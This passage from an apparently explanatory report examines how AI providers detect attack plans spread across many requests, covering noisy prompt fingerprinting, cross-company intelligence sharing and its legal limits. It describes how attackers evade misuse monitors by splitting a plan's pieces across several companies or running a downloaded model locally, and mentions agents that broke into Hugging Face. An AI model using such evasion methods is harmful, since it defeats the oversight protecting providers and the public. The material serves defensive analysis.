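Summaries don't remove every privacy risk either. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) investigates how someone could extract private information from insights like those Clio produces. Some customers avoid the problem through agreements that the provider will keep no data. Anthropic excluded trusted organisations with such agreements from Clio, so the clusters would omit any piece of a plan that passed through one of them.

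Separate services may also be unable to pool their users' prompts, even if the same company runs them. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes that they exchange fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead. The method removes personal details, turns an embedding into a string of ones and zeros, and then flips some of them at random. The chance of keeping each digit is

*p* = *e*^α / (*e*^α + 1),

where α controls how much privacy the service gives up. If α is 0, *p* is 0.5, so the fingerprint is pure noise. If α is 2, *p* is about 0.88. Two noisy fingerprints of the same prompt then agree on about 79% of their digits, compared with 50% for unrelated prompts.

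With 1,000 independent digits, that difference is easy to see. But two pieces of a plan may resemble each other only slightly. If their fingerprints agreed on 60% of digits before the noise was added, they would agree on about 56% afterwards. Among a million pairs of unrelated prompts, more than a hundred would match at least that well by chance, whereas without the noise almost certainly none would reach 60%. These fingerprints are therefore much better at finding a reused trick than at connecting different parts of one plan.

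### Plans spread over several companies

An attacker can also divide a plan among several companies' models. If each company's monitor reviews a cluster only after three suspicious requests, and a plan's six pieces are split evenly among three companies, no monitor will start a review. Identifying the agents that broke into Hugging Face required records from two companies, and by then the attack was over.

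AI companies do share some information. Anthropic writes that it identified who was copying Claude with help from industry partners, which had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It also writes that it passes technical indicators to other AI companies and cloud providers. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been working together against such copying since April. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the company shared intelligence about them with authorities and partners "where appropriate".

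Much of this cooperation goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the three companies helped found. Its *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement, announced in March 2025, under which members exchange information about jailbreaks, suspected attackers and dangerous capabilities. It reports that members have used the agreement successfully and that the forum plans to try sharing information with non-members. The exchange helps a company recognise an attacker or a trick that another company has already identified. Finding a new distributed plan would require matching unexplained requests across companies as they arrive, which the agreement doesn't do.

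Several groups proposed closer cooperation in 2026:

- *Signals in the Noise* (2026) suggests a voluntary scheme like those that financial firms use against fraud, in which providers would share signs of unusual activity without revealing proprietary data.
- The Open Secure AI Alliance plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.
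- Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for a centre where AI companies and the US government would pool what they know about threats. She points out that much of the government's knowledge is classified and that trust between the two sides is low.

Companies may also hesitate to share information for legal and commercial reasons. The forum's agreement had to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, and an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections for those who share. A company that reports an innocent customer could cause that person trouble with several providers at once, so false alarms would do more harm as sharing spread.

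Companies can't share records that none of them has. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded model privately and use it to plan an attack, sending a commercial provider only the pieces that need a stronger model. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, the coordinating model in Brown and colleagues' tests.
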